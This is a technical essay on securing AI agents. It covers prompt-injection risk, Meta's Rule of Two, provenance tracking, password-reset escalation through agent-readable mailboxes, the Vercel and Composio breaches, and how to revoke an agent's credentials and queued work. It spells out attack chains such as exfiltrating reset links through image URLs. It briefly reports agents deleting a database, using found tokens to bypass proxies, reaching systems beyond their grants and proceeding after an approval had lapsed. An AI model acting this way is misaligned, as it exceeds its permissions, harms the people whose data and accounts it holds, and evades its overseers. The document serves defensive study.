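The GitHub attack combined private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, a combination Willison (2025) names in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. EchoLeak also needed all three: the company's files were private, the attacker wrote the email, and the image carried the data out.

Willison lists more than a dozen earlier cases in commercial products and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Vendors cannot do this when a user connects one company's mailbox to another company's web tool, because neither company controls the combination.

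Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule and widens it to cover damage as well as theft. It considers whether an agent can:

- process untrustworthy inputs;
- access sensitive systems or private data;
- change the state of something or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session, the period in which the model works from the same accumulated text. If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer has to find another reliable way to check them.

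Meta presents the rule as necessary until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. The evidence so far supports this caution. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) describes how Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their attacks to each defence instead of reusing fixed texts. Most of the defences had stopped almost all attacks in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against Spotlighting, Microsoft's method of marking outside text so that the model can recognize it, the success rate rose from 28% with fixed attacks to 99% with automated adaptive ones. A defence that stops known attacks may therefore do little against an attacker who adapts to it.

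Meta uses the example of an email assistant that an attacker tells to forward private mail. Its owner could remove any one of the properties, and each choice leaves some harm possible:

| What the owner removes | How she could do it | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Let the agent read mail only from trusted senders | The agent deletes or sends the wrong message by mistake |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Run the agent in a test environment | The agent sends spam |
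| Changes and outside communication | Limit mail to trusted recipients, or approve each draft | A planted email makes the agent's summary false |

A false summary can cost the café owner money. Suppose a planted email claims that a supplier has changed banks, and the agent includes the new account number in its morning report. The agent cannot pay anyone, but the owner may read the report and send money to that account herself.

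### What the Rule of Two excludes and what it misses

Many useful agents need all three properties. The shop's support agent reads messages from strangers, looks at customer accounts and pays out money. Under the Rule of Two, a person has to approve each refund unless the shop has another reliable check. For returned goods, the payment service could look for a warehouse record that the parcel came back. If a customer says a parcel never arrived, there would be no such record, so a person would have to decide.

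Meta concedes that some popular uses don't fit the rule, such as an agent that works in the background, where asking for approval is disruptive or ineffective. The rule can also make an agent much less convenient to use. The travel assistant in Meta's example searches the web and knows the traveller's private details, so she has to confirm every reservation and deposit. The assistant may also visit only web addresses that came from trusted sources, because an address it builds itself could contain her data.

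Some tasks become possible if the agent's permissions change partway through. The agent could first search the web without access to private files, then lose its outside connection before opening them. It must not regain the connection after that, because instructions from a web page may still be in the text the model works from and could lead the agent to send the files to an attacker.

Willison likes the rule but objected to a diagram in which Meta had labelled each pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even if it has no access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers access to sensitive systems as well as private data. An agent without that property can therefore change only things that don't matter much, such as files in an isolated test environment.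 Meta nevertheless replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

The rule holds up under Ayzenberg's reply, but it becomes stricter than it first appears. If every system worth protecting counts as sensitive, an agent that can change one already has two of the properties, so it is not allowed to read untrusted text without supervision. This excludes a coding agent that reads public bug reports and fixes the company's software on its own, an agent many developers would want.

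The rule also protects least when there is no attacker. Meta accepts a coding agent that changes production systems with little human approval, as long as it reads only text from trusted authors. The deletion at PocketOS involved no hostile text, so this restriction would not have prevented it. Meta says that the rule does not cover an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege rather than replacing it. The rule is a good quick test for data theft, but an agent that passes may still be able to destroy a database.

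### Wrong edits and actions nobody can undo

Permission to edit a record allows wrong edits as well as right ones. Suppose the shop's agent can update the price list, and it moves a decimal point so that a coffee machine costs 49.90 euros instead of 499. The service can check that the agent is allowed to edit prices and that the new value is a number, but this edit would pass both checks. If 30 customers buy the machine before anyone notices, the shop has to honour the orders or cancel them and apologize, even after it corrects the price.

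Wrong edits can go unnoticed for longer than deletions. When a database disappears, people usually find out within hours because their software stops working. A wrong delivery address looks like any other address until a parcel goes missing. If a company keeps old versions for 30 days and finds the mistake on day 40, it can no longer restore the original. Even restoring it sooner may erase correct changes that other people have made since.

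Limits on values can catch the worst cases. The shop might require a person to approve any price change of more than 20%, which would have stopped the error above but not a series of smaller ones. For the same reason as with refunds, the limit would have to compare the new price with the price at the start of the day, not just with the previous price.

A delay gives people time to notice a harmful action and stop it. Railway now holds deletions for 48 hours, and some other actions that can't be undone could be held too. A mail service could hold an agent's messages for ten minutes, and the shop could pay each day's refunds together at five o'clock, after an employee has checked the list. The delay helps only if someone checks, and it rules out tasks that need an immediate result, such as sending a customer a login code.

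Emails deserve particular care because they can harm people other than the user. A hijacked agent could send her colleagues links to a fake login page. Microsoft points out that these messages pass the usual tests for forged senders because they come from her account.

Microsoft also advises organizations to use separate roles for gathering evidence and making changes, and to require extra approval for actions such as deleting or exporting data. It recommends practising in advance how to reverse an agent's mistakes, such as creating a large number of support tickets in error. Approval is the weaker part of this advice if people approve nearly everything. It is more likely to work when requests are rare and show the actual change, such as the old price beside the new one.

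### Tracking where data came from

Most of the limits described so far apply to an agent's actions. Other defences check which information led the agent to take them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes these defences as an extension of information-flow control, an older field of computer security that restricts where data may go and what it may influence.

The basic method is to label each piece of data and keep the label attached as the agent works. Suppose a user asks her agent to send the latest invoice to her accountant. The accountant's address is labeled trusted because it comes from her contacts, and the invoice is labeled untrusted because it comes from an email. If that email contains hidden instructions to use a different address, the new address is also labeled untrusted. An enforcement point can require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted attachment, so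 it can refuse the call without deciding whether the instructions were malicious.

A second label recording how confidential the data is would prevent an agent from putting a salary file in a public message. Microsoft's research system FIDES uses labels for both trust and confidentiality.

The labels are hard to maintain when data passes through a language model. Once the model has read an untrusted email, anything it writes may reflect that email. If the system marks all later output as untrusted, it will soon refuse almost everything. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that some systems avoid this by replacing the data with variables. The model that plans the task receives only a placeholder such as "invoice 1", so the contents cannot influence its plan, and other software fills in the real data when it makes the call.

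CaMeL, one of the best-known systems of this type, separates the plan for a task from the data that the task uses. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used for Progent. The agent completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL's protection and 84% without any defence, a reduction of about one in 12. This is a modest loss for an agent that handles payments, although a benchmark with simulated tasks may not reflect what an office would lose.

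*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* reports that existing methods also slow agents down substantially, which matters when a user is waiting for an answer. Somebody has to write the rules about which values must be trusted. And a user who wants her agent to carry out a to-do list from an email would have to approve the steps herself or declare the sender trusted.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) requires such systems to trust only the user's request as a statement of what she wants, and to make no call that changes or sends something unless the call matches what the request authorizes. They must meet this standard even if the model always obeys the attacker, tries every attack in a library and floods the user with requests for approval. The standard excludes covert channels, so a system could meet it and still leak a code one bit at a time.

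Tracking also cannot show whether information is true. A customer may tell the support agent that a parcel never arrived when it did. His message is correctly labeled, the refund follows the shop's policy, and the money goes to the card that paid for the order. A human employee would have little more to go on, and in both cases the limit on how much the shop can lose is what protects it.

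## How a narrow grant can lead to wider access

To prepare a morning report, the café owner's agent needs only permission to read her mail. But other services send password reset links to the same mailbox. An attacker who hijacks the agent can use those links to enter accounts that the grant doesn't cover. The mail service's permission checks won't stop this, because the agent only reads mail.

In *User account access graphs*, Hammann, Radomirović and colleagues (2019) introduced a way to map such routes. In an account access graph, each account, device, password or key is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first gives access to the second. They argue that nobody can judge an account's security by looking at that account alone, because there is often another way in, such as a recovery method or a password manager.

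Some routes require several things at once. Unlocking a phone, for example, might require the phone and its owner's fingerprint, or the phone and its PIN. In the graph, edges into a node that are needed together share a colour, and each colour is a separate way to gain access.

### A mailbox that opens four other accounts

Suppose four of the café owner's other accounts send password resets to her mailbox: a wholesale shop, a file store, the company that hosts her website, and an accounting service. The graph has an edge from the mailbox to each of them. An attacker who has hijacked the agent could get into the shop account in four steps:

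1. The attacker enters the owner's address on the shop's "forgot password" page, which anyone can do.
2. The shop emails her a link for choosing a new password.
3. The agent reads the message and passes the link to the attacker, for example in the web address of an image, as in EchoLeak.
4. The attacker opens the link and sets a new password.

The same steps work at the other three services. The attack fails if the agent can neither send data out nor open the link itself, which is another reason to limit where its output can go.

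Email is the standard way to reset a password. *Comparative Analysis and Framework Evaluating Mimicry-Resistant and Invisible Web Authentication Schemes* (2017) points out that this assumes the mailbox is at least as secure as every account that relies on it. If an agent can read the mailbox, anyone who compromises the agent can use the reset emails to change the passwords on those accounts.

To find everything the agent can open, the owner starts with the nodes the agent already holds. She then adds every node for which the agent has everything that edges of one colour require. She repeats this step until it adds no new nodes. Here the first round adds all four accounts and the second adds none.

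Now suppose she protects the website host and the accounting service with codes from an app on her phone. The reset link alone no longer opens either account, and the agent doesn't have the phone. But she has saved backup codes for the accounting service in her file store. The first round adds the shop and the file store. The second adds the accounting service, because the agent can now get both the reset link and a backup code.

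| What the owner has set up | Other accounts the agent can open |
|---|---|
| The agent reads all her mail | Shop, file store, website host, accounting service |
| Phone codes for the website host and accounting service, with backup codes in the file store | Shop, file store, accounting service |
| The same, with the backup codes on paper | Shop, file store |
| The agent reads only mail labelled "suppliers", which includes all mail from the shop | Shop |
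| The same, but reset messages never get the label | None |

The phone codes help only if the services still require them after a reset. A code sent by email adds no protection, because the agent can read that too. The label works only if the mail service, or a proxy in front of it, enforces the restriction and the agent cannot change labels.

Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* suggests hiding reset links in stored mail until the reader passes another identity check. If the software recognised every reset message, this would remove all four edges and leave the rest of the mailbox readable. The article comes from Material, a company that sells this feature.

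Real graphs are larger. For *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (2022), Hammann, Crabb and colleagues interviewed 20 people in early 2020 and drew graphs of how their accounts and devices were connected, with 30 to 59 nodes each. In three cases, two mailboxes served as recovery addresses for each other, so access to either one gave access to the other. In 14 of the 20 graphs, the node that contributed most to opening others was a phone, tablet or computer. Every participant had a device logged in to at least one account that could open others.

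The participants had an average age of 25.5 and described their own accounts, so these numbers are only a rough guide to other people's accounts. Still, they suggest that an agent with full use of someone's laptop often starts from one of the worst places in the graph.

An attacker can also add edges to the graph. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs*, by Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, extends the model to cover people adding and removing credentials over time. For example, after resetting the shop password, the attacker could add their own recovery address and use it to get back into the shop account even after the owner cut off the agent's access to her mail.

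### The Vercel incident

In April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, disclosed a breach that began with access that an employee had granted to an AI tool from another company, Context.ai. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the tool was a workspace where agents built documents and spreadsheets and could act in a user's other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up for the tool with a work account on Google Workspace, Google's mail, file and calendar service for organisations.

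Vercel (2026) and Context.ai have published accounts that fit together, but they do not explain every step:

| Step | What the companies say | What they do not explain |
|---|---|---|
| The employee connects the tool | The employee granted "Allow All" permissions | Which scopes this included |
| The attacker gets a token | An intruder in Context.ai's cloud systems probably took some users' OAuth tokens in March | How many tokens the intruder took |
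| From the token to the Workspace account | The attacker took over the employee's account | How a token issued to an outside application gave control of the account |
| From the Workspace account to the Vercel account | The first gave access to the second | How it did so |
| From the Vercel account to customers' settings | The attacker moved through internal systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables | Which permissions made this possible |

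Password resets could explain the fourth step, but so could other methods. In *The Vercel Breach* (21 April 2026), the security company Trend Micro lists single sign-on (where one login opens several services), credentials found in mail or files, and another connected tool. Vercel's later updates did not settle the question. Early accounts of the incident also contained serious errors. Trend Micro first dated the start of the attack to June 2024, then corrected this to February 2026, when malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer.

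The environment variables were settings that Vercel passes to its customers' programs, which often include keys for databases, payment services and other outside systems. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive" to stop anyone reading it back, but according to Trend Micro, this option was off by default. The attacker obtained variables that customers had not marked. Vercel says these belonged to a limited group of customers, and that it later found a few more compromised accounts.

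Each of those keys might have given access to another company's systems. Vercel therefore warned customers that deleting their projects was not enough, because a stolen key might still open their production systems until they replaced it. One customer reported that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April about a leaked key that he said had existed only at Vercel. If he was right, at least one key had already leaked by then, nine days before Vercel announced the breach.

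The attacker stole a token issued for an agent's work and used it directly. Neither company describes the agent itself being hijacked. A narrower grant would have given the attacker less to start from. For example, a token that covered only files the employee created with the tool could not have exposed the employee's mail. But the public account has too many gaps to tell whether a narrower grant would have stopped the attack.

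Context.ai also points to Vercel's settings, which appear to have let an employee grant such broad permissions over a company account. Context.ai has an interest in sharing the blame, but its criticism is reasonable if Vercel could have restricted which outside applications its staff connected. Trend Micro recommends that companies treat each connected application as a supplier and review its access regularly.

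### Many grants in one place

Companies that connect agents to other services often hold tokens for many users. Suppose 1,000 people each let a scheduling tool read one calendar. Each grant is narrow, but someone who breaks into the tool's token store can read all 1,000 calendars.

Composio, which provides such connections to developers, suffered a breach of this kind in May 2026. According to Composio (2026), the attacker first got into an internal agentic tool that monitored the company's systems and reported faulty connections. The attacker used this tool to reach automated repair systems with greater access, then added malicious tool definitions and eventually ran their own code in the environment where Composio runs its tools.

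The leak included 5,001 GitHub connections and about 40 connections to other services. Composio says this was about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies a total of roughly 1.7 million. The attacker probably also had access to a cache of 5,241 keys that customers use to call Composio. The leak shows the danger of keeping many grants together, but Composio does not say what permissions the leaked connections carried, so it is unclear how narrow each grant was.

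Composio found that the attacker had also obtained some employees' Gmail tokens and used them to log in to systems that had nothing to do with mail. The attacker did this through "magic links", which are emailed links that let a user log in without a password. Composio recommends turning off magic-link login for secondary systems.

Material's article for Help Net Security describes the Vercel and Composio breaches as the same attack, in which the attacker got in with a stolen OAuth token. But Composio reported that the attacker entered its systems through an internal tool. Composio is better placed to know, although it published its account before the investigation was finished.

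OpenCode said that a breach of its Console might have exposed the AI provider keys of 1.4% of its users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026).

A company can make its token store less useful to a thief by encrypting each customer's tokens with a different key. Composio plans to let customers keep their own encryption keys. An attacker who copied the store would then need those keys to read the tokens, although one who controlled the running system might still capture tokens as agents used them.

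### Permissions that create other permissions

At Composio, the attacker could add tools to the system as well as use the existing ones. Similarly, anyone with permission to create credentials, change roles or approve applications can use it to get more access. Judging a permission by the number of operations it covers can therefore make it look much safer than it is.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* compares two permissions in Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach an organisation's Microsoft mail, files and user accounts. Both permissions let a program list and create permission grants, but one covers 355 endpoints (the addresses at which programs request operations) and the other covers only 11. An agent with the smaller permission could still create a grant that lets another application read the mail of employees who use that application.

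Microsoft gives both permissions its highest privilege level, 4. The equal rating is defensible because the permission with 11 endpoints can be a first step towards much wider access. The paper treats the rating as a weakness of the scale, which does not reflect a thirtyfold difference in the number of endpoints.

Starting a computer in the cloud can have the same effect. Suppose an agent is allowed only to rent one virtual machine, and the machine comes with an administrator's role. If the agent can run commands on the machine, it can act as an administrator. Zhu and Wang (2026) note in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that Amazon and Google both guard against this by requiring a separate permission to give a machine a role (on AWS) or an identity (on Google Cloud).

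Permission to change code can also expose credentials. In June 2026, an attacker used a stolen GitHub token to add code to a service run by the software company Klue, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026). The service connected Klue to its customers' other software, and the added code collected the credentials that passed through it, including access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Klue does not mention an agent, but a hijacked coding agent with permission to change that code could have done the same. An owner who allows an agent to edit a program should therefore count every credential the program handles as part of the agent's blast radius, unless a person reviews changes before they run.

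Zhu and Wang propose checking whatever an agent acquires before the agent can use it. A broker receives the new machine, account or key and holds it while it finds out from the provider what the resource can do. The broker releases the resource only if that fits the task. In their example, an agent has permission to spend 20 dollars on a machine that can only read data, but the provider delivers one with an administrator's credential. A check on the payment would pass because the price and the order are correct, but the broker would not release the machine.

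The broker also has to count free resources. Otherwise, an agent allowed one helper could register four free ones under different names. After a refund, the agent may still have a working credential.

In tests, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of actions and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang prepared these cases themselves, so the result shows that the rules work as designed but doesn't measure how often real agents acquire too much access. Their guarantees also cover only the types of resource that the system can examine.

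No program can work out, for every possible system of permissions, whether someone could eventually obtain a particular right. The calculation for the café owner's mailbox always finishes because her graph has a fixed number of nodes. If an agent can create accounts, machines and keys, the graph can keep growing and the calculation may never finish. Withholding permission to create them, or requiring a person's approval each time, is usually simpler than analyzing a growing graph.

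### Services that offer only broad scopes

Sometimes the owner knows exactly what the agent needs, but the service has no scope that small. *Incomparable Minima* gives an example from Google Analytics. An agent that only lists a user's accounts needs one operation. Its owner can choose between a read-only scope that covers 73 operations and an editing scope that covers 148. Even the smaller scope gives the agent 72 operations it does not need.

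In other cases, each option is broader in a different way. An agent that needs to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, can use either of two scopes. One covers 286 operations across 10 services, including some that change data. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations across 27 services. An owner who mainly fears deletion would choose the read-only scope, while one who mainly fears a leak might prefer the first.

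The paper also tested how six leading AI models choose between such options. The models nearly always avoided a grant if it contained a smaller one that was sufficient for the task. But in 22.1% of 1,708 choices, another option was at least as good as the one chosen on all four of the paper's measures of risk, which included the number of operations and the number of services. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. Its tasks come from Google's and Microsoft's published tables, so the results do not show how often agents face these choices in actual use.

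More detailed scopes would solve only part of the problem. As *Beyond OAuth* argues, no scope can tie an operation to a value held by another service. For example, a payment scope cannot require the amount to match an invoice in a separate accounting system.

When the only available scope is broad, the owner has to trace what every operation it allows could lead to, including operations the task will never use. The owner of the Analytics agent, for example, should check whether the editing scope would let the agent give other people access to the account. If it would, an agent that only needs to read a list could let an outsider into the account.

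### Getting around the enforcing system

A scope limits an agent only if the agent cannot bypass the system that enforces it. Saltzer and Schroeder called the underlying principle complete mediation, meaning that the system must check every access to every object. Zhu and Wang state complete mediation as the first assumption behind their guarantees, and the other systems that check an agent's calls also depend on it.

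An agent that finds a token on disk, as the one at PocketOS did, can bypass a proxy. The software that enforces a grant may also contain a flaw, or an administrator may have left part of it switched off. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that some of their agents had reached systems outside their grants.

An owner can add a barrier that does not depend on the agent's credentials, such as a firewall that lets the agent's machine connect only to the proxy. The agent then could not use a token it found to call another service directly. A hijacked agent might still send the token to an attacker through a service that the proxy allows, and the firewall itself could have a flaw. For critical data, a safer protection is a backup that no credential on the agent's machine can delete.

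## Revoking one agent

Firewalls and backups limit the damage from a compromised agent, but its owner still has to stop it. Suppose the café owner's agent can read her mail and pay her suppliers. At 10:10 she notices that it has confirmed an order she never placed, and she closes its application. That may still leave an access token that works until 11:00, a refresh token on the developer's server, a second agent handling the same order, and a payment scheduled for Friday.

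Cutting the agent off completely takes six steps:

1. Identify every credential the agent holds or could have found.
2. Withdraw its grant at each service, together with the refresh token.
3. Block the access tokens that the service has already issued.
4. Cut off the sub-agents that work under its permissions.
5. Stop the running process.
6. Find and cancel the work it has queued.

She doesn't have to follow this order. In an emergency, she would stop the process and withdraw the main grant together, since each usually takes a few clicks, and look for other credentials afterwards.

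An attack is one reason to revoke an agent's access. Surapani and colleagues also list the end of a task, a change of model or prompt, and the removal of a tool. They recommend four states for an agent: registered, active, suspended and retired. A suspended agent loses its access but keeps its entry in the company's records. This makes it easier to act on a suspicion, because an owner who is wrong can reactivate the agent instead of setting it up again.

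### Stopping the process and revoking the credential

When the café owner closes the process, the program that runs the agent's loop, her bank receives no notice. The token stays valid for anyone who has a usable copy, so closing the process doesn't affect an attacker who copied the refresh token last week.

Revoking only the token makes the bank refuse further payments, but the process keeps running. The model still has everything it has read in its conversation and can still use its other credentials, such as the one for her mail. It may also treat the refusal as an obstacle and look for another token, much as the agent at PocketOS did.

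Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, compare what an owner can conclude from each kind of confirmation:

| What the owner has confirmed | What has stopped | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The service accepted a request to cancel the task | Possibly nothing yet | The task itself, its sub-agents, and actions already prepared |
| The process has ended | That one process | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs, and credentials stored elsewhere |
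| The issuer has revoked the token | Later calls with that token, once every service knows | Other tokens obtained with it, and work a service accepted earlier |

Cancelling an agent's task, revoking its token and confirming that its process has ended may not stop an action it has already queued. In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent reserves something at an outside provider and queues a message to complete the reservation. Its owner then takes all three precautions, but a program on another machine picks up the message and completes the reservation.

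Cancelling a task is weak evidence that the agent has stopped, because the main protocols treat cancellation as a request. Zhu and Wang note that a cancelled task may take time to stop under the Model Context Protocol, and that A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, guarantees only an attempt to cancel. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found that in several widely used agent frameworks, an action can still take effect after the user cancels a run or it times out.

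### Withdrawing the grant

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request for revoking a token. A compliant authorization server must accept this request for refresh tokens and should accept it for access tokens. If the server can revoke access tokens, then when it revokes a refresh token it should also invalidate the access tokens issued under the same grant.

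A server that revokes an access token isn't required to revoke the refresh token too. If the refresh token still works, the agent's software can use it to fetch a new access token within seconds. The right thing to revoke is therefore the refresh token or the whole grant.

Under this standard, only the application that received a token can ask the server to revoke it. That suits the cases Lodderstedt and colleagues had in mind, such as a user logging out or uninstalling an application, but it is less useful when the application itself may be compromised. The café owner can instead withdraw the grant at the bank, usually on a page that lists the applications connected to her account. The standard allows for this but leaves the method to each service.

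The server reports success even when the submitted token was already invalid, so an administrator who pastes in last month's token by mistake gets the same reply as one who revokes the live token. If the service refuses a harmless test call made with the live token, that is better evidence that the revocation worked.

An agent may have several grants at one service. According to */oauth2/token/revoke*, a page in the documentation for Ping Identity's login software, revoking a refresh token revokes everything issued under the same grant, but tokens from other grants need separate requests. If the café owner connected her agent once to read mail and again a month later to send it, she may have two grants to revoke.

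### How long a revoked token keeps working

After the issuer records a revocation, the service that receives the agent's calls still has to find out. A self-contained token carries its permissions, its expiry time and the issuer's signature, and the service can check all of these without contacting the issuer. It therefore keeps accepting a revoked token until the token expires.

Suppose the café owner revokes a 60-minute token ten minutes after the bank issued it. If the agent takes one action a second, it can still take 50 × 60 = 3,000 more actions in the remaining 50 minutes. Those 50 minutes count towards the time *t* in the loss bound. A five-minute token would allow at most 300 more actions, but the agent's software would have to fetch 12 tokens an hour instead of one.

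ezeep's *Token Revocation*, from the documentation of a cloud printing service, states plainly that nobody can revoke an access token there. The token lapses after an hour at the latest. Until then, ezeep forbids an application to use an access token once its refresh token has been revoked. Honest software will obey this rule, but a hijacked agent or a thief has no reason to.

A service can shorten the delay by checking each token it receives with the authorization server that issued it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines this exchange. The service sends the token, and the server replies that it is active or inactive. An agent that takes one action a second would cause 3,600 checks an hour.

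To save traffic, the service may store each answer temporarily. Storing answers for 60 seconds cuts the 3,600 checks to 60, but a token revoked just after a check keeps working for up to a minute, which allows up to 60 more actions. Richer leaves the storage time to the designer and says that highly sensitive systems can store nothing. Checking every time is probably worth the extra traffic for a payment service, but a minute's delay hardly matters for a service that only returns opening hours.

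The issuer can also send a message as soon as something changes. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a set of these messages for cooperating services and explicitly includes "human or robotic users". One message reports that a session has ended. It can identify a single session or a combination such as a user and her laptop, in which case the service ends every matching session, including those the user opened herself. The message can therefore single out an agent only if the agent has its own session or identity.

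Another type of message signals that credentials have changed. Its standard list of credential types includes passwords, certificates and security keys but not API keys, although two services can agree on other types. The OpenID Foundation has approved the profile as a final specification, according to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*. An agent's owner still has to find out whether the services the agent uses send these messages and act on them.

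### Google's deleted API keys

Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured the delay at a large provider. He writes for Aikido, a company that sells security software. In each of ten trials, the researchers created a Google API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. They also tested two other kinds of Google credential. At one action a second, the delays they measured would allow these numbers of actions:

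| Deleted credential | Delay before it stopped working | Most actions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| API key, longest trial | Nearly 23 minutes | 1,380 |
| API key, median trial | About 16 minutes | 960 |
| API key, shortest trial | Nearly 8 minutes | 480 |
| Newer type of key for Gemini, Google's AI model | About 1 minute | 60 |
| Service account key, for programs | About 5 seconds | 5 |

The numbers of actions are upper limits because a deletion reaches Google's servers at different times, so some reject the key earlier than others. One minute after the deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. But an agent or a thief can repeat a rejected request until it reaches a server that still accepts the key. In one comparison of locations, 82% of requests from the eastern United States succeeded in the first minute, compared with 32% of those from Southeast Asia.

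Google's console immediately removes the deleted key from view and shows a message that it no longer works. Google first closed Leon's report as "won't fix" because, as he understood it, the delay was a known property of the system. On 22 May 2026, Google reopened the report with its P0 label, which marks urgent bugs. Ten trials are enough to show that the delay existed, and the much shorter delay for service account keys is good evidence that Google could shorten the delay for API keys. Leon advises treating deleting an API key as a 30-minute operation and watching for further use during that time.

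Even a short delay can defeat a revocation. Leon cites research by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that deleted AWS keys kept working for four seconds, long enough to create new credentials. Deleting the old key does not disable a new one, so the owner also has to look for keys, accounts and grants that the agent created before its access ended.

### Cutting off sub-agents

Suppose the café owner has an ordering agent and a bookkeeping agent, and both pass payments to the same payment agent. The ordering agent also gives work to a stock agent run by a wholesaler. She wants to cut off the ordering agent and everything that depends on it.

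If her software cuts off every agent that received work from the ordering agent, it also stops the payment agent, which the bookkeeping agent still needs. If it covers only the agents she runs herself, it misses the wholesaler's stock agent. *VERA* (2026) describes both errors and avoids them with a calculation on the network of delegations:

**agents to cut off = R(G) − R(G without e)**

G is the whole network, and e is the delegation that the owner withdraws. R is the set of agents whose permissions trace back to her through at least one unbroken chain. At first, R contains all four agents. After she withdraws the ordering agent's permissions, it contains only the bookkeeping agent and the payment agent. The difference between the two sets is the ordering agent and the stock agent, so those two should be cut off.

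The formula assumes that one chain is enough to justify an agent's access. If the owner had required both of her agents to authorize every payment, losing either one should also stop the payment agent. *VERA* acknowledges that such policies need a different calculation.

The payment agent keeps its access, but it should not finish a payment that only the ordering agent had authorized. Zhu and Wang would let it continue work only if another current grant fully covers that work and the system has first recorded the switch to that grant. Without this record, the payment agent could keep using permissions that the owner has withdrawn.

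Revoking one agent depends on knowing who delegated what to whom. *DelegateGuard* (2026) sends every new delegation through software outside the model, so that withdrawing one permission also withdraws those derived from it. But if the ordering agent bypassed this software by copying its token into a message to the stock agent, no record of the delegation exists, and the owner can be sure of stopping the stock agent only by revoking the token.

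Macaroons make part of this easier, because a service can reject every token derived from a grant by refusing the grant's identifier. The café's bank could refuse every token derived from grant 417 without knowing how many sub-agents had received one. But it could not use this method to stop one sub-agent without stopping the others.

### Queued and half-finished work

Revoking the agent's token may not stop the café owner's Friday payment. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed. If the agent's own application holds the schedule, the payment will fail on Friday because it needs a valid token. If the bank has already accepted a payment order, revoking the token does not cancel it, and she has to cancel it with the bank.

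The hardest case is a request that timed out, because the bank may have paid or may never have received the instruction. If she assumes it failed and pays the supplier herself, she may pay twice, so she should first ask the bank for the payment's status.

Services can reduce this problem by checking the grant again when they carry out an action. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tried this with coding agents that fixed a bug, tested the fix and then tried to publish it. In 12 runs, the agent lost its approval to publish to the live system before it tried to do so. A service that checked only whether the files and the destination had changed accepted all 12 publications, while one that also checked the approval refused them all. In 11 of these cases, the agent then published to a test system, for which it had separate permission, so the refusal did not waste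 its work. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents stop by themselves. Five models had instructions listing the approvals an action required. When they were told in time that an approval had lapsed, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models stopped nearly every time, while Qwen and Gemma stopped less often. Without notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change. Notifying the agent is therefore worthwhile when its task ends or its permissions change, but it gives no protection if an attacker controls the agent.

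Zhu and Wang compared the methods on a single action that an agent had already scheduled. The action went through in both tests that used cancellation alone, and in the one test that withdrew the grant without blocking the action at its destination. It failed in both tests that withdrew the grant and blocked the action at its destination. Zhu and Wang chose the cases and ran them on one machine with simulated services, so the tests explain why late actions get through but don't measure how often they do.

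Zhu and Wang's system also distinguishes work that has certainly stopped from work whose status nobody can establish. Suppose one service reports an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and another reports an empty incoming queue just before the message arrives. Both reports are true, but the work hasn't stopped because the message is still in transit. The system therefore confirms that work has stopped only when it can account for every message. If a service cannot supply that evidence, the result is "indeterminate", however long the owner waits, and it tells her where she still has to look.

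### Shared keys and forgotten agents

Cutting off one agent takes longer when it shares its credentials. To stop one of the five reporting agents without interrupting the other four, the company has to give each of the others a new key before it deletes the shared one. If each replacement takes five minutes, the compromised agent has another 20 minutes, enough for 1,200 actions at one per second. Deleting the shared key immediately avoids this delay but stops all five agents. The company might reasonably wait if the key can only read sales figures, but it should not wait if the key can delete them.

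The company also has to know who uses the key. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, by an author from the compliance software company Sprinto, describes a token that an agent shares with two other automations someone set up a year earlier. When the agent retires, nobody can tell which permissions belong to it and which the other two still need, so it is tempting to leave the token active.

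Token Security, which sells software for managing the identities of agents and other programs, found that 65.4% of the agentic chatbots it examined had never been used but still had live credentials. Token Security's chief executive says in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* that 51% of these chatbots' external actions used hard-coded credentials (fixed keys written into their settings) instead of OAuth. Those actions have no OAuth grant to revoke, so somebody has to find the key, delete it, and replace it wherever else it is used.

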